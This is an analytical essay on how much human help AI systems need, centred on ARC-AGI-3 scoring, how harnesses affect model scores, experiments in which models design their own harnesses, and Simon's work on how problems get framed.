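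If this is right, developers have to repeat much of their help for each new field, such as tax law or drug discovery. This repetition is easy to miss because it all takes place before a user types anything. For Go, developers did not have to supply training data or judge results, because the program generated its own experience and the rules determined the winner.

The Foundation adds that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. This goes too far, since an excellent judge who knows nothing about engines can't diagnose a faulty gearbox by reasoning alone. It is more plausible to claim only that people can get started in an unfamiliar domain with less knowledge and with vague or late feedback.

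Later results in 2026 make the claim about knowledge harder to maintain. When the Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, the best model scored 0.5%. The Foundation later reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and, on the setup it uses to compare different companies' models, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). The games use no language and avoid resembling existing ones, and the private games differ from the public ones by design, so a model can't solve them just by recalling facts about a familiar domain.

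The scores are weaker evidence against the claim about feedback, because every level has a definite winning condition and the game shows when the player has met it. Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. If so, part of the rise would reflect the help the Foundation describes. The Foundation tries to discount such preparation, but companies don't have to reveal what their models trained on.

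### The recurrence test

In all these cases, it matters less whether people helped before or during a task than whether they must help again for the next one. Let F be the help that people give once, m the help they give for each task, and n the number of different tasks. The average help per task is then

F/n + m.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero but m stays the same. For a person, evolution and schooling belong mostly in F, and a colleague's advice on today's job belongs in m.

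Suppose two systems need human help, measured in hours of work. System A takes 100,000 hours to develop and then needs six minutes of help per task. System B takes only 1,000 hours to develop, but someone must spend an hour framing each task for it.

| Different tasks | Average help for A (hours) | Average help for B (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.001 |

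The two systems need the same average amount of help per task at 110,000 tasks, and beyond that A needs less. A can be very general despite needing so much help at the start, because the same preparation serves every task. B's hour of help is tiny compared with 100,000 hours, but if B can do nothing without it, B can't complete a single task alone, however many tasks it contributes to.

The Foundation's claim about reasoning models requires another term. Suppose each domain contains k tasks and needs D hours of its own for collecting knowledge and building checks. The average becomes

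F/n + D/k + m.

Adding more domains does not reduce D/k. If D is 5,000 hours and a domain has 100,000 tasks, this term adds three minutes to each task. If the domain has 1,000 tasks, it adds five hours to each, and it will do the same in the next domain of that size. A system could therefore look almost independent of people in programming, which has a vast number of tasks, and still depend heavily on them in small specialities.

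### Where the test fails

The test fails if the developers foresaw the tasks. Suppose they know a test's 500 tasks in advance and spend ten hours writing a separate solution to each. All 5,000 hours fall under F, and m is zero, so the system seems to need no recurring help. Yet it won't be able to do task 501 until someone spends another ten hours writing a solution. The Foundation has built an example, a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. To prevent this, a tester needs tasks that are new to the developers too, as Chollet requires.

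The count of tasks can also mislead. A chess program that plays a million games needs very little help per game, but it has done only one task. The number of tasks, n, is three for AlphaZero and 60 for MuZero. MuZero's 60 include 57 Atari games, and whether these are all different tasks is debatable. Counting them as one gives a much higher average amount of help per task.

Hours are also a poor measure of help. The advice to colour the squares of the mutilated checkerboard takes seconds to give, while a user might spend an hour on a prompt that makes no difference to the answer. Ideally, m would include only help that the system needs, and a tester can find out whether the system needs the help only by taking it away.

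Finally, developers can move recurring help from m to F by updating a system after it fails. If users report that a model can't plan bridges, the company can train the next version on bridges, and users will no longer need to help with them. Each update counts as development because it happens before the next user's task, but if every new kind of task requires another update, people are still helping with each kind. The test therefore needs a fixed version of the system, and any account of how much help it took to extend the system's range should include the updates between versions.

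## Is the software around a model part of the system being measured?

Fixing the version of a system leaves open which parts belong to it. A language model only receives text and returns text. For it to play a game, another program has to turn the screen into text, send it to the model, find a move in the reply, make that move, and decide how much of the earlier play to include next time. This program, called the harness, controls the model's input, memory and available actions. People usually write the harness, so it can contain a lot of human help.

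Most of the evidence on how much a harness matters comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 games. On one game, a model scored 0% with a plain harness and 97% with a different one.

### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press any of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. An easy opening level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

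The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For one level, it is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the Foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one (the third of five, for example). If the human needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it would have scored 25%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ratio is squared because half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person would be too generous. A cap also limits the credit for beating the baseline.

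In practice, the system in this example would score zero rather than 1%. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which is 50 here.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%. The total score is the average over all the games.

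Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or run a program between moves without lowering its score. But if it forgets what a key does, it has to press the key again to find out, and that extra move lowers its score.

### The case against handmade harnesses

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced that it would test models for its official leaderboard without a harness, meaning software built specially for the task. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. The Foundation wanted to measure the models' intelligence, not the human intelligence used to design a system for the test. It also argued that a future AGI would not need such help with each new task.

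People who build harnesses can post their results on ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Entries must be general purpose and reproducible, but for ARC-AGI-3 the entrants report their own scores on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation considers work on harnesses economically valuable but warns against treating the scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

Its main evidence came from an experiment in which the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves instead of rereading all of it. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

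The Foundation concluded, soundly, that the model could read the grids and reply in the right format, since otherwise no harness of this kind could have helped. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The Decoder, a news site, reported the result the same way, as 97.1% on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. But the paper lists the researchers' three games as ls20, ft09 and vc33, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. If that list is complete, the harness took the model from zero to nearly full marks on a game its designers had not prepared for. The two results show that the harness helped very unevenly, but not that familiarity was the reason.

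A contest that the Foundation ran in the summer of 2025 supports its case better. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it explored those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while the best language model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games when the full test came out. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two sets of games differ. Still, nobody would call StochasticGoose the more general system, because its designers knew what kind of game to expect, and that knowledge was useful only in new games of the same kind.

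### What the minimal prompt gives away

Even the official prompt partly frames the problem. It begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Without these sentences, a model that received only grids of numbers would have to consider whether they were damaged images, weather maps or a code. The software around the model also supplies the grid, the permitted moves and the number of the current level. In Simon's terms, people have fixed the states and the moves but hidden the test for a solution.

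The human players had at least as much information as the models. They had come to a testing centre to play and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they too knew that the games had solutions. OpenAI points out that nobody tells the models how the Foundation will score them. A model that explores carefully because it was told to win will lose marks for the extra actions.

The prompt has also changed. It originally told the model that its whole reply would be carried to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread from around June 2026, the Foundation then reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to pass information forward. The change is small, but someone chose to advise the model on how to play a long game. The Foundation now calls its own software the "Standard harness", which is more accurate than "no harness".

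### What the plain harness discarded

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had blamed the models for their low scores. It found that they often saw what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook the game for a different one, or completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

OpenAI read this analysis and looked at the records of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation, attributing much of the model's confusion to two features of the harness.

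First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most about 42 grids. By move 60, it might have no record of something it learned on move 5.

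OpenAI replaced both features with settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

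OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had a stake in the result. It also reported the two settings together, so we don't know how much each contributed. But the explanation is plausible, since OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and the harness removed that reasoning. This may also explain one of the failings the Foundation identified, because a model that has lost its reasoning from one level will have trouble applying the lesson to the next.

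The 38.3% result should not be compared with semi-private scores, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The choice of games matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness. The Foundation's April paper says that the private games are much harder than the public ones, but its later testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

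Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but did not object to general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies might then compete under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

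He was right to concede, because a shared harness can favor some models even though it is the same for all of them. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more if the harness discards it than a model that learned to write everything down.

### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Foundation tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own company designed, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, all on the semi-private games:

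| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. It made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness, although oddly "none" scored higher than "low". It hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 34 points more with effort set to "none" than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Foundation's policy is to use single runs rather than averages, so the differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little.

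In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so the model should have had little or no private reasoning to retain. The gain of 61.5 points therefore probably came mostly from the adapter's better handling of the rest of the history. A test that switched on one adapter feature at a time would settle this, but the Foundation did not publish one.

The best run in the Provider Adapter, where the model could remember, also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run in the Standard harness. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

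Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did so too, and explains that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, since both scores come from the Standard harness. The correction is useful, but the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra had to discover whatever the adapter preserved. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory, it still earned less than half of the marks on the public games. A high score required both a model that could work out the rules and a harness that kept what the model had worked out.

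The Foundation decided to publish both kinds of score from then on because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its company designed for it. The Foundation did not claim that either score showed Astra was AGI, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

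It also promised to label each score with its harness, but the table in ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists Astra's family at 99.95% and GPT-5.6's at 7.78%, repeating the comparison TNW had to correct. By November 2026, the same table had GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Without knowing the harness, we can't tell whether the newer models still depend on their companies' memory features.

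### Memory and strategy

A harness can help a model retain information it has found, or it can supply information the model would otherwise have to find. These are very different kinds of help, but either can raise a score from near zero to near the maximum.

Suppose that in some game the blue squares are walls, the orange shape is the player, and a level ends when the orange shape covers a white ring. If a harness contained those facts, the game would already be framed. The harness would supply the representation (walls, player, ring) and the test for success, leaving the model only to search for a route. Someone would also have to write new facts for the next game, so in the recurrence test this help belongs in m, the help that people must give for every task.

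Retained reasoning preserves the model's own framing from one turn to the next, but it supplies none of those facts. If the model never works out that the white ring matters, even a perfect memory will contain only its mistakes. In the plain harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to frame the game again before every move, with only its brief notes to start from. People designed the memory, but only once, for every kind of long task, and nobody has to do anything more when the next game begins.

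Compaction is a less clear case, because a summary leaves things out, and deciding what matters is part of framing. The Foundation's best argument for the Standard harness is that the model has to make this decision itself. Astra responded by inventing a compact notation for its notes. But the adapter doesn't hand the decision to a person either. OpenAI's engineers set up the procedure for summarising, and none of them reads a game and decides that the white ring matters.

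The comparison with people also supports counting memory as part of the system. The Foundation's human players had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking from one key press to the next. A person with severe amnesia might do badly at these games and still be excellent at working out how unfamiliar things work. We automatically count a person's memory as part of the player because it is inside the head. A model's memory is a file that some program has to send back to it, so an evaluator can remove it and still seem to be testing the whole model.

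Legg and Hutter define an agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so a model that sees only the last 42 grids is one agent, and the same model with a summary of everything before them is another, with neither more truly the model. The harness is always part of the agent under test, so a score describes the model and harness together, and testers should name both. Whether the harness makes the score weaker evidence of generality depends on what people put in it.

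Many harnesses fall between memory and strategy. A harness might include advice to try every key once, watch what changes, and assume that later levels reuse earlier rules. This advice doesn't frame any particular game, but it would help with the private games and be of little use for drafting a contract. The Foundation calls such preparation domain-specific overfitting and excludes it from the official leaderboard, along with strategies for single games. In the recurrence test, it belongs in D, the help that people give once for each domain.

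TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The scores alone can't show whether Opus 5 had been able to work out the games all along or whether Nvidia's engineers had told it how to approach them. To find out, someone would have to read the harness and remove whatever would be false or useless outside these games.

A model can also get its strategy from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games, and that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi's company was promoting its own software, and the games are public, but the second result is what we would expect if framing is much of the difficulty, because a player with a manual no longer has to discover what the game is about. Although no person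 framed the games for Gemini, its score doesn't show whether it could have framed them itself.

### Harness ideas that move into the model

The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. The Foundation's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022, researchers applied this technique from outside the model, through the wording of their prompts. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released it in 2024 as part of a model, o1. Users no longer have to ask for the steps, and people no longer describe a reasoning model as an older model plus a harness.

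The Foundation expects the best ideas from harness research to follow the same path, provided they are general enough. Compaction has already gone part of the way. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so the model and its memory are adapted to each other, and any customer can switch the feature on. The Duke team's idea of letting a model search its own history with code could plausibly follow. A list of which colours are walls in one game would not, because no company would gain from building it into a product for millions of users.

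If that is right, the market partly separates general help from specific help, but not reliably. A company that cared enough about its ARC-AGI-3 score could train a model on general advice about such games, and the advice would then no longer appear in any harness. The Foundation gives models no tools in its official tests, but it acknowledges that a company could be running its own tools behind the interface, where outsiders see only the replies.

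## Can AI systems build their own representation of a problem?

When people put a strategy into a harness, they do some of the framing for the model. If framing is a separate ability that machines lack, somebody will always have to do this. Roitblat claims that current models lack this ability. He grants that a program can search for a solution or for a better way to represent the problem, but he thinks it can't switch between the two unless its designers built in both.

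### Simon's reply

In 1973, Simon argued that a machine could structure an ill-structured problem for itself, one small part at a time, using the same methods that it used on puzzles. His architect starts with little more than the words "design a house". These bring to mind a floor plan and a structure. "Structure" brings to mind supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and wiring. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers or looks up some requirements. The house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and each square foot of its surface loses k units of heat per hour for every degree of difference. The heating must therefore supply

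k × A × 75 units per hour,

where A is the surface area in square feet and 75 is the difference in temperature. This subproblem has a definite test for a solution, although the client never mentioned it.

Simon's proposed program alternates between two processes. A solver like the General Problem Solver works on the current subproblem, while a second process looks for familiar features and retrieves related goals, constraints and options from a large memory. Whatever it retrieves changes the problem the solver is working on. A robot could use its senses in the same way, correcting its representation whenever an action had an unexpected result. Simon concluded that solving ill-structured problems requires no unknown kind of mechanism. He could also point to a program he had just built with a colleague, Hayes, which read simple written instructions and turned them into input for a solver.

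He admitted that when someone works on a problem in parts, the solution to one part can spoil another. The order also matters, since an architect who begins with the facade will design a different house from one who begins with the floor plan.

A more serious difficulty is that the right idea must already be in memory. Simon observed that a solver tends to fit new information into the formats it already has, which preserves existing ways of framing a problem. His account explains how a machine could assemble a representation from familiar parts, but it is less clear how the machine would find an unfamiliar one. He also noted that the programs of his day lacked the very large memory his scheme required. Language models have something like that memory, so they are a better test of his account than anything he had in 1973.

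### How people change a representation

Craig Kaplan and Simon studied the harder case in 1990, using the mutilated checkerboard. In a passage that Roitblat quotes, they compare solving such a puzzle to looking for a diamond in a huge, dark room, where a person who has groped around for several minutes might do better to look for the light switch.

Kaplan and Simon gave people one of four boards. One was blank, one had coloured squares, and the other two had alternating words on their squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The puzzle and its answer were the same on all four, but people with the bread-and-butter board solved it about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints. The familiar pair of words makes it easier to notice that every domino covers one of each. One graduate student without such a cue worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled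 61 pages of a notebook but didn't solve it.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that people find a new representation of a problem by searching for one, with much the same methods they use to search for a solution. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" approach, because it treats insight problems as ordinary problems with a huge or poorly defined space to search. Proponents of the rival theory of representational change emphasise that solvers have to give up an assumption their knowledge led them to make. If Kaplan and Simon are right, framing a problem differs from solving it in what the solver searches through, and there is no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do both.

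Knowledge can also make a change of representation unnecessary. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better on the mutilated checkerboard but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players already think of squares as light or dark, which is a useful way to represent the problem. This fits Simon's account of retrieval from memory. It also means that a correct solution doesn't prove that the solver reframed the problem.

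Hints do not always help, either. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes a test of 168 people on a puzzle about rearranging squares. A hint about where to search and a hint about how to represent the problem each had little effect on its own. A solver has to be able to use a hint, and so may get less help than people offer.

The solver must also decide when to stop groping and look for the switch. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) treats this as a question of cost. Let R be the solver's current set of concepts, π a solution made from them, and C(π, X) the cost of finding and carrying out that solution to problem X. The cost of solving X with those concepts is then

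C(X | R) = min C(π, X), over every solution π that R allows.

A problem can have a solution under R that would take too much effort for anyone to find. On the mutilated checkerboard, for example, ruling out a covering takes a great deal of effort without the idea of colour and very little with it. Changing to a new set of concepts, R′, is worthwhile if the effort of finding R′ plus C(X | R′) is less than C(X | R). A solver doesn't know these quantities beforehand, so it has to guess whether to switch from its lack of progress.

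### Solving before framing

Some evidence suggests that language models start solving problems too early. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares how people and models reason. On less structured problems, successful reasoning began by picking out the relevant features, but the models usually started generating a solution right away. They could follow a good reasoning plan when given one, but rarely chose the right plan themselves. This supports part of Roitblat's claim, at least for the models of 2025.

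A model may be able to use a better representation of a problem even if it doesn't choose that representation itself. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models received reformulated problems. A reformulation could split the problem into clearer parts, recast it in a more suitable form or remove incidental details, but it could not use the answer. Picking the best reformulation for each problem after marking the answers raised accuracy to between 80.0% and 86.4%. These figures assume that the best version is always chosen, and they include some luck, since a model that attempts several versions of a problem has several chances to get it right.

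### Astra's notes and programs

Later models have done more of this work themselves. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model has to find a representation as it plays. ARC Prize examined how GPT-6 Astra did this, mainly through the notes the model chose to carry from turn to turn. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and the direction the player faces. Like the three numbers for the missionaries and cannibals, the note keeps only a few facts, but here the model selected them.

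Astra's notes also defined moves. In a game with mechanisms that extend and rotate, the harness let Astra act only by clicking cells of the grid. Astra recorded what clicking particular cells did, as in "rotate=(49,18)", and then planned with those operations: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 refer to mechanisms by their colours. Someone who had not worked out the game could not understand the plan, and no person had written the notation for Astra.

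ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For each game, Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, model its state and search for a route. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened, much as Simon's robot was supposed to do.

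This is good evidence against the claim that a machine can only adjust numbers within a representation that people have chosen. It is weaker evidence that a machine can come up with unfamiliar ideas. Positions, walls, patrols and rotation are common in games and programs, so Astra may have been assembling known concepts, as Simon's architect does. ARC Prize also picked the examples because they stood out, and doesn't report how often Astra's notes were wrong. It advises treating the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

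### Models that write their own harnesses

Astra wrote those programs for a game it was already playing, but a harness has to work on games its author has never seen. The author must decide what the model will remember and whether it will receive pictures, rows of symbols, lists of objects or only the latest changes. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models could design harnesses and then improve them from experience.

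They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of the nine combinations three times. Each of the 27 runs went as follows:

1. The model received the rules of the interface and the software for contacting a game and calling the same model as the player. It wrote a harness with OpenCode, a general coding tool that people had built and that stayed the same throughout. The instructions suggested no design.
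2. The harness played short trials of two games. If it failed to run, the model saw the logs and could repair it up to ten times.
3. The working harness played five development games, including those two.
4. The model received its own code with the scores, costs and records of play. It could change anything or leave the harness alone.
5. The new version went through the same trials and games, and the model then revised it a second time.

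No person edited the code or gave advice between stages. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions from every run on the five development games and on 20 held-out public games, which had no influence on the revisions. The average scores on the held-out games, out of 100, were:

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 |
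| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 31.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

(The overall averages and the other eight rows imply the two figures for Astra.)

The first versions averaged 24.54, but individual harnesses ranged from 0 to 97.14. The best models could therefore design a representation for unfamiliar games, while the weakest achieved almost nothing. A low score could come from a bad harness or a bad player, so Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play through harnesses built by others. Sonnet's harnesses still scored near zero when Sol used them, which suggests that the harnesses were the problem. Terra and Luna did no better with Sol's harnesses than with their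 own, so their low scores seem to come from how they played.

The revisions raised the average by 8.42 points on the development games, from 26.13 to 34.55, but by only 2.80 on the held-out games, from 24.54 to 27.34. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between these two gains the harness adaptation gap:

(34.55 − 26.13) − (27.34 − 24.54) = 5.62 points.

The first versions had done about equally well on both sets of games, so the gap opened during revision. On average, only a third of the improvement carried over to other games. Chollet warned that developers who know the test will prepare for it, and here the models were the developers. The size of the gap is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.78 to 9.77, and leaving out one development game reduces the gap to 3.02.

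The held-out gain is even less certain. Its interval, from −1.44 to 7.35, is consistent with either no average benefit or a useful one. Scores rose over 15 runs and fell over 12, but many of the changes were small, and scores also vary between tests of the same harness. When one unchanged harness played the 20 games ten times, its scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37.

The revisions differed greatly between two runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, three development games had stopped because the harness allowed only 100 decisions. The second revision raised the limit to 120, described the shapes of objects to the player and kept a memory of completed levels. The held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost the same cost. In the other run, the first revision replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. Over the two revisions, the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99 and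 the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18. Losing the earlier context may well have caused the lower score, given what happened to Sol in ARC Prize's plain harness, but several things changed at once.

### Knowing when a new design is better

These models did not get stuck on one approach, although Roitblat's argument suggests they would. Of the 27 first revisions, 22 reorganised how the harness worked, for example by changing its memory or when it consulted the player, but none replaced the basic type of harness. All 54 revisions changed the harness, although the instructions allowed the models to leave it unchanged, and even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. The models readily changed their designs but were poor at judging whether a change was worth keeping.

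Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that the average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68) instead of 2.80 if each run had used whichever of its three versions scored highest on the development games. Only five runs would have ended worse than they began, and nine would have kept their first version. A program could apply this rule without human judgment, but Lehmann and Vahdati devised it after they had the held-out results, so it still needs a test on new runs.

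People have built better harnesses for some of the same models. Tycho, which Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague developed, scores 100 on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. At the same reasoning effort, Opus 5's own harnesses averaged about 40 on 20 of those games. The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the value of human guidance. Tycho's developers used all 25 games to choose among four designs, so they had no held-out set. Tycho also made roughly 600 model calls per game, compared with about 18 for Opus 5's own harnesses. The models had been instructed to keep costs down, which may have discouraged them from making so many calls.

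Money alone doesn't explain the gap either. Another human-steered harness, Retrodict, scored 99.86 with Sol for about $26 per game, while two of Sol's own harnesses cost more than $31 and scored about 44. Retrodict and Tycho both keep a complete record of play, but Sol's harnesses keep only short notes or a short run of earlier calls.

Two revisions are also far fewer than a human engineer would expect to make, and Lehmann and Vahdati cite a system that improved over 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting changes. Their own experiment cost at least $18,129 in model use, and they estimate another round would cost about $5,200. They used one kind of task and one set of development games, and the public games may have been in some models' training data.

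The fixed coding tool also limits the conclusion. People built OpenCode, which was itself a harness that the models worked in while building their own. People also decided when each model would revise its harness and what feedback it would get. In the recurrence test, most of this human work belongs in F, since the same tool and procedure served all 27 runs and would serve many more. That work doesn't make the models' designs less their own, but the experiment can't show whether a model could have set up the whole process.

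### The olympiad without translators

In one case from mathematics, people stopped doing one part of the framing. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

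How much the translators contributed depends on the problem. The first one asked for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n,

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. If α is 2, for instance, the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. The statement is almost formal already, so translating it gives little away. Another problem concerned a snail trying to cross a board with hidden monsters. Its translator had to decide how to represent what the snail knows and what counts as a strategy. AlphaProof did not solve that one, although its difficulty may have had nothing to do with the translation.

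In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model worked from the ordinary text of the problems, so people no longer had to translate each one. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. According to their developers, each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. Google still gave its model some help with the domain, including a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

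This reduces human framing, but only by a little compared with the framing done by the people who set the problems. They define the objects, pose a precise question and choose problems that a well-prepared student could solve. The models still had to choose useful concepts for their proofs, as someone facing the mutilated checkerboard does, but they were working on problems known to have solutions.

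### The test for success

ARC-AGI-3 leaves more unstated than an olympiad problem does, because the player has to discover the goal. But the game still confirms a win, so a model that guesses wrongly can try again. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the explicit goal was a high score at a reasonable cost. The models could decide how to represent the games but not what would count as a better harness.

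Simon's architect has no such test to discover, because the client may not know whether a larger kitchen matters more than a lower price until they see a drawing, and may then change the budget. To test this part of framing, someone would have to give a model an unclear situation, let it propose its own criteria and see whether the people affected accepted them. The model would not need to have chosen the task itself. A model could do everything Astra did in the games and still fail, if it designed a house that met its own criteria but was not the one the family wanted.

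## Does choosing which problem to solve belong to intelligence?

In Simon's example, the family decided it wanted a house, and the architect worked on the problem the family had chosen. AI systems are usually in the architect's position. Some people think this is irrelevant to how intelligent a system is, because the choice of problem depends on what the system wants or is allowed to do. Others think that recognising a worthwhile problem takes hard thinking, and a system that can't do it lacks part of general intelligence.

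### The oracle that waits for a question

A prominent defence of the first position is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, published in Nature in February 2026. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that current language models qualify.

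Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that the four authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass Turing's test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers. But people set the olympiad's problems, so a medal is not evidence that a model is good at choosing problems.

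The authors concede that current models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But the authors write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

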